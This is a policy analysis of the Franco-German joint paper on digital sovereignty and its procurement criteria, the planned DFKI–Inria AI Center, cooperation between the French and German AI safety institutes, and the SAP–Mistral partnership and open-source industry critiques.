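The enforcement and substitutability dimensions are the most useful for judging a single purchase. On the skills and research dimensions, the buyer mostly assesses itself. If nobody at the Bremen hospital understands its records system, the hospital will depend on its supplier, whatever the supplier's nationality.

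Even the criteria for a single service need work before anyone can use them. Before a buyer can turn "Transparency regarding percentage of ownership share" into a tender question, it has to decide how far down the chain of subcontractors to go and what evidence to accept. The task force was supposed to define measurable indicators, but its criteria only name things to measure, such as the location of employees, without units or thresholds.

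### Risk, weights and compensation

The section on applying the definition contains three ideas. The first is that requirements should rise with risk. A town's booking system for tennis courts needs less independence than its ambulance dispatch system, because people can die if the dispatch system fails. Where necessary, a buyer can make this distinction within one product. The ambulance service might require a European supplier for the database of emergency calls but accept an American one for the map. The governments expect this approach to save money and paperwork where little is at stake.

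The second idea is that the six dimensions can carry different weights. The English text bases the definition on "different weightings and the potential accumulation of individual dimensions" but doesn't specify any weights. The French text doesn't mention weightings and refers instead to criteria and categories.

The third is the compensation rule: "Strengths in one dimension can – depending on the context – compensate deficits in others". A service with a foreign parent company might compensate with open formats, a tested exit plan and engineers in Europe. The governments see this as pragmatic and good for competitiveness, while critics such as Fermigier think it could allow sovereignty washing, which means presenting a service as sovereign when it still depends on a foreign supplier. The words "depending on the context" suggest that compensation has limits, perhaps for the ambulance system,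 but the text does not set any.

The joint paper contains no weights, scores or pass marks, so two careful buyers can reach different results about the same service. Suppose both give it 2 points out of 10 for enforcement and 8 for each of the other five dimensions. A buyer who weights all six equally gets an average of 7, while a buyer who gives enforcement half the weight gets 5. If both require at least 6, only the first would buy the service, although both would have followed the joint paper.

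The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (October 2025) came out eight months before the joint paper and uses a stricter method. It grades cloud services on eight objectives, each with a fixed weight, from 5% for environmental sustainability to 20% for the supply chain, according to the table reproduced on the blog dri.es. In the tender that first used the framework, suppliers answered 43 questions. Nine concerned only the contractors and subcontractors, and 19 were repeated for every technical layer of the service, because a sovereign company can run its service on a foreign storage system.

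Each service receives a weighted score and an assurance level from 0 (exclusive foreign control) to 4 (complete EU control). The lowest level on any objective becomes the level of the whole service. The Commission required at least level 2 and used the score only to compare the bids that reached it. A supplier with level 4 on seven objectives and level 1 on the eighth would therefore have been excluded, however high its score. Under the joint paper, a buyer could let the seven strengths make up for the weakness.

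The Commission's levels also fit the hospital's situation well. Its guidance describes level 2 on strategic sovereignty as a service that keeps running after losing access to the underlying technology but no longer gets updates and security patches. The Bremen hospital would be in this position after a break with Microsoft. With the joint paper alone, the hospital would find the same dependency but have to decide for itself whether it was acceptable.

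Fixed scores also have drawbacks. The Commission found that checking suppliers' declarations about themselves took buyers considerable effort, and it wants more standardised questions and evidence next time. A small town could hardly repeat the exercise for every program it buys. The joint paper's looser approach is easier to adapt to a small purchase but gives the town much less help in deciding.

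### What the governments left out

The joint paper excludes defence and national security, so it covers a health ministry choosing a cloud for vaccination records but not a defence ministry choosing one for military plans. Some of its criteria still refer to defence, however. Under skills, the governments ask for expertise "particularly in the area of security and defence industrial key technologies", and under substitutability they mention NATO standards.

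Private organisations are one of the four holders of digital sovereignty and can suffer when a supplier fails. Yet no conditions apply to their purchases, so they are free to do nothing about that risk.

The text provides no new public money either. An authority that wants to apply the criteria when it spends public money needs approval through the normal budget process and must respect proportionality and cost efficiency. For example, a ministry that prefers a European product costing 20% more would have to cover the difference from its own budget and justify it. Elsewhere, the governments write that a European ecosystem "requires strategic state investment". This does not strictly contradict the budget rules, because the governments are describing what Europe needs without committing anyone to fund it in this text.

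The governments also make enforcement of the criteria conditional on respecting the EU's international trade commitments. If a trade agreement gives a foreign company the right to bid for a public contract, the preference for European holding companies cannot take that right away.

### Where AI appears

AI is not one of the six dimensions. The English text mentions it five times: among the fields in which Europe has critical dependencies, in the name of the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, twice in lists of key technologies in which Europe should lead, and among the uses for new computing centres. The text does not mention frontier models, training data or who holds a model's weights.

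The ministers gave AI more prominence when they presented the paper than it has in the text. In the BMDS press release, Le Hénanff cited the first uses from a partnership between the German software company SAP and the French AI company Mistral AI as evidence that sovereign European AI can meet the needs of companies and public offices. Neither company appears in the paper.

A buyer can still apply the general criteria to an AI model. Suppose a clinic in Lyon uses an American chatbot to summarise doctors' letters. The top holding company has its head office in the United States, so the clinic would have to ask whether that country is a trusted partner. The clinic should also have an exit plan, which might mean testing a second model on the same letters every few months. A software bill of materials would list the code around the model but would not show what the model had learned or from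 which data. The Commission's framework, by contrast, includes data and AI among its eight objectives and covers how far models are developed, trained, hosted and governed under EU control.

The joint paper is also vague about events like the June order, which had just cut customers off from a model. Its criterion on extraterritorial law is about foreign access to data. An exit plan and a second supplier would help against a cut-off, and the governments list protection against "technological restrictions" among their general aims, but none of their criteria mentions export controls. The Commission's guidance does mention them, and allows limited exposure at level 2 and none for member states at level 3.

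## How the French-German Center on AI is meant to work

DFKI and Inria have run joint AI projects since 2020. The French-German Center on AI would provide their partnership with offices, permanent programs and a unit for turning research into working prototypes. The institutes have described these parts only in general terms. Their announcement contains no budget and does not specify who will choose the projects or own the results.

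### From a memorandum to a center

Researchers at the two institutes had worked together for years before their managers put the partnership in writing, prompted by the French and German governments. The governments signed the Aachen Treaty in January 2019, and a joint declaration that October provided for a French-German network for AI research and innovation, according to the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research (2025).

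DFKI and Inria signed a memorandum of understanding in Saarbrücken on 22 January 2020, the treaty's first anniversary. Such a memorandum records the partners' intentions and usually creates few legal duties. DFKI (2020) reported that more than 80 people had spent the previous two days at a workshop in Nancy looking for common ground. They settled on AI systems that can explain their results, language translation, medicine, better chips for AI, climate and education. A steering committee of managers from both institutes was to turn these topics into projects.

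Tobias Hans, then premier of the Saarland, said at the signing of the partnership that the institutes had a common vision for AI and "digital sovereignty in Europe". The sovereignty language used in June 2026 therefore dates back at least six years, which is another reason to doubt that the US order on Anthropic's models inspired the Center.

On 22 May 2024, at VivaTech, the institutes renewed the partnership for three years. According to DFKI's *VivaTech 2024* (2024), it included joint summer schools, workshops and regular working meetings. The institutes signed a second agreement the same day, with Triathlon Transfer, based at Saarland University, to help AI start-ups from each country find customers and investors in the other.

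In November 2025, French centers took part for the first time in the annual meeting of Germany's university AI centers, held in Saarbrücken at DFKI's invitation, according to DFKI's *German and French AI Competence Centres Strengthen European AI Sovereignty* (2025). The French centers came from Toulouse, Paris, the Côte d'Azur and elsewhere. Later that month, the institutes gave their talk on a "bi-national AI Research Powerhouse". Artefact's program note listed trustworthy AI, data spaces, quantum technologies and cybersecurity as shared subjects, and mentioned connecting the two countries' "national ecosystems".

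The June 2026 agreement came almost a year before the 2024 renewal was due to run out. The institutes described it as taking the partnership to the next level, but did not explain whether it replaces the older agreement or runs alongside it. If the 2020 steering committee continues, the Center already has a body that can choose projects. Otherwise, the institutes have to create one.

### What the two institutes already do together

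DFKI's overview of the cooperation describes nine joint projects carried out by teams drawn from both institutes.

NEARBY is about brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain and turn them into commands. A care home resident who can't use her hands might one day get a robot arm to bring her a glass of water by imagining that she is moving them. This can already work in a laboratory, but the electrodes on the scalp pick up weak signals that differ between people and change over the day. Recalibrating the system for each user takes a long time, and the usual electrodes need gel on the skin.

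The NEARBY team recorded the brain activity of people using such interfaces over a longer period, to find out what varies and write software that can handle it. DFKI's part includes a secure system that processes the recordings and removes identifying information. The team wants to publish the recordings as an open source database. Its long-term goal is a device with simple dry electrodes that works all day without recalibration.

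RoGSiLT is a project on translating text into sign language and videos of signing into text. German Sign Language and French Sign Language have their own grammar, so a program cannot simply replace each word with a gesture. Few videos with matching translations are available to train a system, and one trained on a handful of signers may fail with someone who signs faster or in a different style. Computer-generated signing also tends to look unnatural.

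To deal with the shortage, the RoGSiLT team is building *parallel corpora*, large collections of signing videos paired with text. It also uses self-supervised learning, in which a model first learns patterns from unlabelled material. The model can learn how hands and faces move from thousands of untranslated videos, and then needs fewer translated ones. Working on two sign languages allows the cost to be shared, and a method that succeeds with both is less likely to depend on the quirks of one.

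The third project, ENGAGE, is about computing for AI. Neural networks need a lot of training data, which can be expensive or unethical to collect. For example, it would be unethical to have children run in front of cars so that a car's cameras can learn to recognise the danger, but a simulator can produce the scene thousands of times with different streets, weather and clothes. ENGAGE is based on the idea that simulations will increasingly generate such data while the network is training. The simulator and the network then have to run at the same time on the same machines, which is presumably why the project's full name refers to "next generation computing environments".

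The other six projects include farm robots that must follow technical and legal rules, AI for small devices with little memory, and factory planning that adapts when a supplier is late. Most of the work is applied research on fairly narrow problems, and none of the nine projects is an attempt to build a frontier model. RoGSiLT uses large language models, the kind behind chatbots, as one of several tools.

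DFKI's descriptions cover the teams' goals but give hardly any results. They do not show how often a joint project has led to something a customer could buy, which would be the most useful thing to know because the partnership's next step is meant to bring research to market.

### The parts of the Center

According to DFKI, the Project Factory at the core of the Center will turn joint research into prototypes and software. University research projects often end with a paper and some code that only the researchers who wrote it can run. The Project Factory is meant to go further, for example by producing a program that a hospital can test for a month.

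Companies from both countries will get direct access to projects. The fields DFKI names are health, mobility and Industry 4.0, a German term for factories whose machines exchange data and adjust to one another. For example, a machine builder near Stuttgart might bring DFKI and Inria the problem of a robot that stops whenever a part arrives slightly bent, and the company's engineers could work with the researchers on a solution.

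The institutes plan researcher exchanges, joint summer schools and careers that span both countries. They had already agreed on summer schools in 2024. Cross-border careers would be newer and harder to arrange, because Inria belongs to the French state and DFKI is a non-profit public-private partnership under German law. A researcher who moves from one to the other changes employer, labour law and pension system. The institutes have not described how they would make that move easier.

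The Center will also include a think tank on the social effects of AI. It is supposed to improve the public's understanding of AI and advise politicians and companies on regulation, ethics and technical standards. DFKI already runs a center for trusted AI, CERTAIN, and in 2024 announced a partnership on trustworthy AI with the French research institute SystemX. However, the two institutes would be advising on rules for technology they also develop with companies, while relying on money from the governments they advise. A separate budget or an outside board would make the think tank's advice easier to trust, but the institutes mention neither.

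DFKI describes the Project Factory as open to universities and AI clusters from Germany, France "and beyond", as well as companies and public offices. The centers that met in Saarbrücken in November 2025 are obvious candidates to join, and Inria's head, Sportisse, mentioned AI clusters when he explained what the Center should draw on. The announcement leaves open whether a group in Toulouse or Tübingen, for example, could propose projects and receive money, or only contribute to projects that DFKI and Inria had chosen.

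Much of the design formalizes existing cooperation. The institutes already had joint projects, summer schools and help for start-ups. The Center would add the Project Factory, the think tank and a permanent structure. The permanent structure could be the biggest change, because separate projects end when their grants do, and the people who learned to work together move on.

### One project from proposal to product

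NEARBY is a good project for testing the design. Saarland Informatics Campus' *Working Together for Applied AI* (2026) describes the team's presentation at VivaTech on 18 and 19 June as the conclusion of the project. The institutes signed the agreement on the Center on the morning of 18 June. Suppose the researchers now want to turn their findings into a headset for care homes.

The first step would be a proposal, which under the 2020 memorandum would go to the joint steering committee. The announcement of the Center does not name a committee, a deadline or any criteria for choosing between proposals, such as one for a headset and one for a sign language program for railway stations.

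Once a proposal was approved, the team would need funding. DFKI depends on the projects it wins, so its half of the team would probably need a grant or a paying company. Inria is a state institute, so its researchers might be able to start months before the German funding arrived. A shared fund would prevent that delay, but the institutes have not announced one.

Next, the Project Factory would build the prototype. Its staff would have to combine the team's software with dry electrodes, build both into something an elderly person can wear comfortably, and test it outside the laboratory. This takes hardware engineers and designers as well as AI researchers. DFKI calls the factory "agile" and "flexible" but doesn't say how many engineers it would have or how long a project would last.

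A company could join at this stage, perhaps a hearing aid maker experienced in selling small medical devices. "Direct access" could mean that the company watches the work, pays for part of it or gets a license to use the results. These terms matter because the company would be unlikely to spend millions on a headset if a competitor could copy the software the following week. The institutes have published no rules on patents, licenses or exclusive rights.

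They have not defined a company "from both countries" either. The French subsidiary of an American group might qualify because it employs engineers in Grenoble. It would fail the joint paper's criterion on the top holding company, but that criterion does not bind the Center. DFKI already has people from American companies on its supervisory board, so it seems unlikely to exclude all American companies.

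If the NEARBY team publishes its database openly, as planned, a start-up in Bordeaux and a company in California could both use it. Researchers everywhere would benefit, and other teams could check the findings. But Europe would have no special claim on the resulting products, which is one reason good joint research may do little to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

Finally, the company would turn the prototype into a product. It would have to test the headset on many more people, get the approval the EU requires if it sells the headset as a medical device, and set up production and repairs. DFKI expects companies to bring applications "swiftly to market maturity", which is optimistic for anything medical. A scheduling program for a factory could reach the market much faster.

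If no existing company wanted the headset, the researchers could start their own. The institutes are best prepared for this step, since they have supported start-ups together for years. They presented twelve start-ups at VivaTech in 2025, according to DFKI's *Impetus for Franco-German AI cooperation* (2025). DFKI also belongs to Southwest X, a consortium for founders. Philipp Slusallek, who heads DFKI's Saarbrücken site and coordinates the work with Inria, said in a release on the science news service idw that the partnership helps start-ups assess their technology and connects them to markets in both countries. A headset company would also need investors, and the Center has announced no investment fund.

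### Timetable, places and money

The institutes planned to begin setting up offices in July 2026 and to launch the first programs in late 2026. Deutschlandfunk's *Deutschland und Frankreich planen gemeinsames KI-Zentrum* (2026) reported that they would build the Center by the end of the year, but in DFKI's own announcement the institutes promise a step-by-step start and give no completion date.

The offices will be at existing DFKI and Inria sites, but the institutes have not named the cities. Saarbrücken is the most likely choice on the German side. Slusallek works there, the city is close to the French border, and the head of the Saarland's state chancellery attended the signing. Saarland University wrote in July that the Center should make Europe more independent of the big technology companies but also "advance the Saarland". There is less evidence about the French site, though Nancy,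 which hosted the 2020 workshop, would be convenient.

No budget for the Center appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell how large it will be. Bär, Germany's research minister, said the Center would help keep Europe from "being sidelined", but she promised no money in the statement DFKI published. A month later, the Franco-German Ministerial Council mentioned the institutes' research in a single line, alongside a battery project, and gave no sum for either.

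The funding matters more than usual because the institutes promise a "permanent, institutionalized structure". DFKI's grants pay for projects that end, but a permanent office has to pay rent and salaries every year, including years when the institute wins fewer grants. Ministries could cover these costs with a fixed annual payment, or the institutes could use their own funds, which would probably keep the Center small.

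It is unclear how much of the Center existed by early December 2026. The last clear public information dates from July, when the Center was still a plan. Since then, neither institute seems to have announced an opening, a director, staff numbers or a first call for projects. This does not prove a delay, because "late 2026" was not over and offices inside existing buildings can open without much publicity. The best sign that the Center had started work would be a published call with a deadline and a stated amount of funding, because other institutes could then apply.

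### The agreement between the AI safety institutes

France and Germany agreed on another AI partnership at the Ministerial Council on 17 July 2026. It links two public bodies that deal with the risks of AI: INESIA, the French national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, and DE-AISI, its newly established German counterpart. They will work with both countries' ministries, according to Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security* (2026).

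The Center would build things such as a sign language translator and look for companies to sell them. Its think tank will advise on the social effects of AI and on rules, but no one has asked it to test new models for a government. An AI safety institute, by contrast, examines what powerful models can do and how they might cause harm. For example, its staff might spend a week trying to get a new chatbot to help plan a cyberattack, and then tell their government how far they got.

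The Ministerial Council's conclusions reflect the difference. The governments listed the work of DFKI and Inria under competitiveness, with chips and nuclear fusion, and put AI safety in a chapter on strengthening society, with the protection of children online. The two areas still overlap. Inria was a founding member of INESIA in 2025, and Bär expects the Center to do research on "secure and trustworthy" AI. A method that Inria's researchers develop for checking a medical program could also help INESIA's testers.

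In the conclusions, the governments describe a "future collaboration" in which the safety institutes will share good practice and build their abilities by exchanging knowledge and expertise. The governments also want to contribute to European work on AI safety. They do not mention joint tests of particular models, shared staff or money. According to MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026), the joint statement they issued the same day covers the development of AI as well as its safety, and they meant the partnership to complement existing EU and UN frameworks.

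Germany has also agreed to cooperate with Britain. The two governments say they want to keep an expert and up-to-date understanding of what advanced AI can do, according to the *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, reproduced by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce.

The dispute between US officials and Anthropic over how serious Fable 5's weakness was shows why governments want this. If INESIA or DE-AISI had tested the model beforehand, the French and German governments could have formed their own view. But once the June order took effect, Anthropic could not have let French and German testers use the model without an American license, because they were foreign nationals.

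## The governments' case for a graded standard open to trusted partners

The French and German governments tied their digital sovereignty requirements to risk and left room for suppliers from trusted countries, rather than defining sovereignty as buying only from European companies. They barely explain these choices in the joint paper, but ministers explained them at VivaTech and, four weeks earlier, before a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence. Le Hénanff and David Amiel, the minister for public accounts, testified under oath at the inquiry, and the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 46* (2026) records their answers.

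### The ministers' reasons

While Fable 5 was switched off, Wildberger told the audience in Paris that "this is no longer an access debate", Davies reported. He presumably meant that having access now does not guarantee having it later, so customers should judge a supplier by what they could still do if the rules changed. A tax office that has tested its standard letters on two AI models can switch to the second if it loses the first, but an office that has built everything around one model is stuck, even with a good contract.

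Amiel described sovereignty as the capacity to set one's own laws, not as self-sufficiency. He saw three threats to it: foreign laws that reach European data, a "kill switch" that suddenly cuts off a service, and a steep price rise for something the state can't replace. He added that some suppliers are reassuring on one of these points and less so on another. This is the best argument for judging a service on several dimensions. A French company that stores a town's data in its own closed format protects the town from American courts, but it can still double its price when the contract runs out. If the town instead runs American software on its own machines and uses open formats, it faces nearly the opposite risks.

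Cost is another reason to match requirements to risk. The French state spent €4.2 billion on digital technology in 2025, including €368 million on office computing. Amiel told the inquiry that 90% of the office computing money went to suppliers outside Europe, above all Microsoft. Replacing them would mean redirecting about €330 million a year for office computing alone. Amiel said that anyone who promised an immediate, total and painless exit was telling stories.

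France was already setting priorities in this way before the joint paper came out. In April 2026 its national health data platform chose Scaleway, a French cloud company, to replace Microsoft's Azure, because health data is among the things the government wants to protect first. The government is moving more gradually away from Oracle, whose databases are slow and expensive to replace. The state's central purchasing body will stop selling Oracle software to new customers but will let existing ones renew.

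The governments' case for partnership starts with the technologies Europe lacks. Le Hénanff conceded that in some fields, such as software and microprocessors, France would never be sovereign or would become so only through a very long and costly effort. *Digitalministerium hofft langfristig auf europäische KI-Modelle* (2026) reports that in July the German government still only hoped that European AI models would establish themselves in the long term. A rule excluding American models now would leave many offices with a weaker tool.

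Weaker tools create their own security problem. Amiel said that French officials were already using free consumer chatbots at work without permission because the chatbots work well. If a ministry gives its staff a sovereign assistant they find useless, they will paste confidential memos into ChatGPT at home. The joint paper's insistence on competitive products addresses this problem, though it can also look like a concession to industry.

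The ministers' last reason is trade, where their case is less complete. When Sophie-Laurence Roy, a member of parliament from the far-right Rassemblement national, called for public bodies to buy only French, Le Hénanff replied that French companies limited to the French market would be dead. That is a good argument against buying only French, but a weaker one against buying only European, since the EU has 450 million people. She also said that French AI and quantum companies sometimes need customers in the United States, and they could lose those customers if Europe closed its own market. The EU and the United States both belong to the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement, which opens many public contracts on each side to the other's companies.

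Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry, said a representative of the American administration had described the EU's planned package on technological sovereignty as grounds for higher tariffs. Le Hénanff declined to comment on threats, but said that France had nothing against any country and that Europe did not need to apologize for wanting its own technology industry.

### Two national certificates

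A common text was hard to reach because France and Germany had disagreed for years over whether a cloud service owned by a foreign company can be secure enough for sensitive data.

France's answer is SecNumCloud, a certificate that the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards to cloud services after a demanding audit. Since March 2022 its rules have also covered protection from non-EU law. The supplier must have its head office in the EU, and shareholders from outside the EU may hold no more than 24% of its capital or voting rights individually, or 39% together. Le Hénanff told the inquiry that the certificate helps protect France from extraterritorial laws.

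The ownership limits allow foreign technology. S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, runs Google's cloud software and obtained the certificate in December 2025. Google could not have obtained it under its own name. France was therefore already accepting foreign partners, with strict conditions on who owns the certified company.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI, has published a catalogue of requirements for cloud services, called C5, since 2016. The requirements cover matters such as encryption and who may enter the data centre, and an auditor checks whether the supplier meets them. The supplier must also disclose where it keeps data and which courts have jurisdiction. Any company can pass, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have all done so. A German buyer learns from the disclosure that an American court could demand the data, and then decides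 whether to accept that risk.

Each approach has drawbacks. SecNumCloud leaves buyers with fewer services and suppliers with fewer investors. Le Hénanff described a visit to Sekoia, a French cybersecurity company that needed more than €100 million. Its head feared he would not find the money in Europe, but American investors were interested. A cloud company in the same position might have to choose between American investment and its SecNumCloud certificate. C5 avoids that problem, but it does not stop a foreign authority from using the powers that the supplier has disclosed.

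### The dispute over a European certificate

Both approaches came up in the negotiations on the European cybersecurity certification scheme for cloud services (EUCS). A single European certificate would spare suppliers a separate audit in every country. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published a first draft of the scheme in December 2020, with three levels of security and no limits on foreign ownership.

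France, with support from Italy and Spain, wanted the highest level to include protection from non-EU law, much as SecNumCloud does, and later drafts included it. A May 2023 draft limited the top grade to suppliers that had their head office in the EU and were not controlled by a non-EU company. Amazon or Microsoft could have reached that grade only as the junior partner in a European company.

The Netherlands, Sweden, Ireland and other countries objected, as did American technology companies. They feared higher prices, less choice and a trade dispute, and doubted that a shareholder's nationality belonged in a security standard. Germany's government hesitated but did not lead the opposition. It asked for a political discussion, which was reasonable, since technical experts were being asked to settle a question of foreign policy.

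In March 2024 a new draft dropped the requirements on head office and control. Suppliers would instead have to disclose where they store and process data and which countries' laws apply to them, which is close to the German approach. The following month 18 European companies, including Airbus, Orange and Deutsche Telekom, protested. Deutsche Telekom, a large German company, was therefore asking for the French rule, so the dispute did not divide strictly by country. The EU had still not adopted the scheme when the two governments met for the Berlin summit in November 2025.

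### What each side got

Le Hénanff told the inquiry in May that France had a "décomplexée" (unashamed) wish for European preference, and that this came less naturally to Germany. She reasoned that nobody can prefer European services without knowing which ones count as European, so she hoped to agree on a definition first and then use it to write the preference into CADA, the cloud and AI law that the European Commission was about to propose.

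The drafts of the joint paper are not public, so we can only infer which government won which clause. But Le Hénanff listed the French proposals four weeks before publication, and most of them appear in the text. She wanted to take into account where a company has its head office, its staff or contractors in Europe, and the European share of the value it creates. The first became the criterion on the top holding company. The other two became indicators under economic value, with the softer wording that the location of employees "may be considered". She also mentioned where a service hosts its data, but the published text has no separate criterion for this.

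France also got foreign law recognized as a risk, along with support for strategic public purchasing and for protecting European companies from harmful takeovers. It did not get SecNumCloud's ownership limits. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked whether a service could be sovereign if its capital came from outside Europe, and whether the talks with Germany had made progress on this. Le Hénanff's reply did not address this. A cloud company headquartered in Paris and 45% American-owned would meet the joint paper's head-office criterion but fail SecNumCloud.

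The clauses that fit Germany's wishes are the opening to trusted partner states, the respect for trade agreements, the freedom of private buyers and the compensation rule. They mostly limit the clauses that fit France's wishes. The word "preference" does not appear in the English text. Merz had said in Berlin that he did not want to exclude any supplier that followed the rules, and the paper contains little that would require him to do so.

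The governments left it to the Commission to set the standards for the most sensitive data, the question that had blocked EUCS. France can read this as an invitation to extend SecNumCloud to the whole EU, and Germany as a request for encryption and better disclosure. Leaving the standards undefined probably made agreement possible.

At VivaTech, Lescure gave the political reason for accepting such a compromise, saying that "Europe moves" when France and Germany align. France had pushed for ownership rules in EUCS without firm German support and lost. A looser text with German support may well get further in Brussels than a strict French one, but if each side can interpret it differently, negotiators could also fail to agree when they have to write a law.

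### SAP and Mistral AI as the governments' example

Le Hénanff cited the partnership between SAP and Mistral AI as evidence that the approach works. In June she referred to first uses but did not name them.

SAP's main product is *enterprise resource planning* (ERP) software, which organisations use to manage their accounts, purchasing and staff. On 18 November 2025, the two governments announced that they intended to form a partnership with SAP and Mistral AI, according to BMDS's *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025). The plan had four parts:

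- a sovereign ERP system with built-in AI for French and German administrations
- AI for financial work, such as sorting invoices and checking accounts
- digital agents that help officials draft texts and help citizens fill in forms
- joint laboratories and training

The governments and companies were to sign a binding framework agreement on funding and management by mid-2026 and introduce selected uses between 2026 and 2030. A board chaired by ministers would steer the work.

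The companies also have a commercial partnership, which does not depend on that agreement. SAP (2025) says it will offer Mistral's models, chatbot Le Chat and tools for building AI applications through SAP's own platform, so customers can build applications without sending their data elsewhere. The offer is open to any industry, with a special branch for public services and regulated sectors, starting in Germany. For example, a city treasurer who already uses SAP could have a Mistral model compare each invoice with its order, without needing a separate contract with an American AI company.

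Much less is in use than the plans suggest. Mistral AI's *SAP and Mistral* describes a first chatbot deployment, to be followed by automated purchasing. French customers that need SecNumCloud hosting will have to wait until 2029 for SAP's full range, according to LeMagIT's *SAP décline une « souveraineté à la carte »* (2026). LeMagIT's *SAP et l'IA* (2026) reports that few French-speaking SAP users seem to be starting AI projects inside their ERP systems, partly because they do not know what SAP offers.

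The best evidence that officials can work with European AI is a different project that Amiel described to the inquiry, in which 10,000 French officials were testing an assistant built on Mistral's best models. The assistant runs on SecNumCloud-certified servers at Outscale, a French cloud company, and the government planned to extend it to the whole administration in 2026. Amiel did not mention SAP in connection with it.

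The governments' part of the partnership has stalled. On 9 October 2026, Die Welt reported that Germany had left the project. A government spokesperson had said it had no current plans to buy from Mistral and that the companies would continue on their own, according to the Chinese news site 环球网's *德国退出示范项目，因为欧洲“AI独苗”靠不住？* (2026). Days later, the digital ministry denied that it had withdrawn and said the cooperation continued unchanged, according to heise online's *Digitalministerium stellt klar* (2026).

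Both statements can be true, because Germany had made no binding commitment. On 3 December, the Bundestag's *Keine Verpflichtung bei KI-Partnerschaft von Mistral und SAP* (2026) summarized a government answer confirming that no binding framework agreement existed. The government had only signed a letter of intent in November 2025 to explore closer cooperation. Le Hénanff had presented the partnership as evidence in June, but almost six months later it had missed its mid-2026 deadline and still lacked an agreement. The partnership shows that two European companies can combine their products, but it does not yet show that the two states will buy the result.

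SAP's other business better illustrates the governments' idea of partnership. In September 2025 it announced a service that would bring OpenAI's models to German public offices, which its subsidiary Delos Cloud would run on Microsoft's Azure technology, according to OpenAI (2025). Two months later SAP made agreements with Microsoft and with Bleu, a French cloud company, to keep cloud services available to European customers during political tensions or sanctions, Techzine reported. German offices would get an American model that Europe cannot match, through a German company that has planned for a crisis. But Microsoft and OpenAI would still have to obey an American order like the one Anthropic received.

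Germany has also gone ahead with buying a sovereign AI platform for its federal government. In May 2026 Deutsche Telekom and SAP placed first in the digital ministry's tender. Langkamp reports in *Telekom to Build Sovereign AI Platform for the German Federal Government* that Google and the German IT company adesso had challenged the procurement but withdrew their complaints. Officials will first use the platform to process documents, summarize texts and find information, roughly the same tasks the partnership with Mistral was meant to help with.

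## The case for firm requirements: European ownership and open source

Many of Europe's open source companies think the two governments chose mostly good criteria but didn't require anyone to follow them. Their French association, the CNLL, represents more than 300 small and mid-sized companies (CNLL, 2026). APELL, the European umbrella association, represents national associations from eight member states, including France and Germany (APELL, 2026). The EuroStack initiative, a group of volunteers from industry and technology, campaigns for a "Buy European" law.

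The three groups overlap. Fermigier (2026), in *LOTEC*, introduces himself as co-chair of both associations, co-founder of EuroStack and head of the software company Abilian. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be. Their members would also sell more under the rules they propose. But the groups have wider support. The day before the Berlin summit of November 2025, more than 100 businesses, organisations and individuals published a Declaration of Digital Independence, which APELL initiated.

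### CNLL's verdict on the joint paper

CNLL responded the day the joint paper came out. In *Commentaire — Sur le Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty*, Fermigier (2026) called the paper a real gain in doctrine. He particularly welcomed the criterion on the top holding company, which he said used exactly the wording his associations had argued for and set a precedent for later debates. Open source and open standards appear in three of the six dimensions, which he said was new for a Franco-German text of this kind. He also welcomed the attention to skilled jobs, the location of research and access to space, which he thought the European Commission's framework covered weakly. He wanted private firms included because they make most of the purchases that keep Europe dependent, which one study puts at €264 billion a year.

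His first complaint is that the governments created no duty and committed no money, so the paper is "doctrine, not an instrument". EuroStack had explained nine months earlier why voluntary guidance tends to fail. Suppose a purchasing officer in Lille picks a European supplier because a guideline recommends it. A rejected American bidder can challenge the decision in court, where the guideline carries no weight against the binding procurement law on equal treatment. The officer knows this and ignores the guideline. EuroStack's *A Proposed Framework for a "Buy European" Regulation of Strategic Digital Procurement* (2025) describes the Commission's earlier guidelines on strategic purchasing as "almost universally unknown, unused, and unapplied". That is an exaggeration, but the legal point is good because it applies even to an officer who wants to buy European.

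Fermigier also thinks the paper came too late. It appeared seven months after the Berlin summit, although EuroStack, the Commission and APELL had all published similar ideas by November 2025. It also came after the Commission's proposal for CADA on 3 June. CNLL's *European open source strategy* (2026) compares that proposal with a draft from late May. The principle of "open source first" had become a duty to encourage open source, with broad exceptions, and the administration could now decide whether to publish code paid for with public money. CNLL counted two setbacks on 3 June and three in its commentary two weeks later. The commentary blames American lobbyists and diplomats without giving evidence.

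Nobody can know whether an earlier Franco-German text would have prevented these changes. Le Hénanff had hoped to use the definition to write European preference into CADA, but it came too late for the drafting stage. The two governments could still use it in the negotiations that followed.

Fermigier also sees the term "trusted international partner state" as a weakness, since the governments have not defined it. EuroStack would drop the language of trust and ask only whether a supplier's ownership and control are European, not whether the supplier is "dodgy". A buyer can look up a head office in a company register but has no way to establish whether France currently considers the United States trustworthy.

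The joint paper encourages open source without requiring it, although in the press release BMDS spoke of its consistent use. CNLL wants a requirement it can hold buyers to, and APELL has asked for open source to be the default in all public IT purchasing.

The German side of the industry has similar demands. SUSE, a company with German roots that sells the open source operating system Linux to businesses, presented *An Open Letter from Europe’s Open Source Industry*, which asks for a binding rule in CADA. Public bodies would have to check whether a suitable open source product exists before they consider a closed one, and keep a record that auditors can inspect. The letter warns that a data centre on European soil can still run software that its users can't inspect, change or replace: "The buildings become European. The dependency does not." The rule is milder than the slogan "open source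 first" suggests, because a ministry could still buy Microsoft Office if it showed that it had looked at the alternatives.

### Why small software makers want separate contracts

Fermigier wants public buyers to sign separate contracts with the software's maker, for subscriptions and support, and with an *integrator*, a company that installs the software and connects it to the buyer's other systems. He considers this measure the most decisive for the economic survival of European open source, but the joint paper doesn't mention it.

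Suppose a company of fifteen people in Nantes writes an open source program for school records, and a region wants to install it in 200 schools. If the region puts all the work into a single €5 million contract, the company is too small to bid. A large integrator wins, downloads the program for free, as the license allows, and charges for installation and training. The integrator may owe the company nothing, even though the company fixes the program's security flaws. With separate contracts, the region could pay the company, say, €300,000 a year for support and hire the integrator for the rest.

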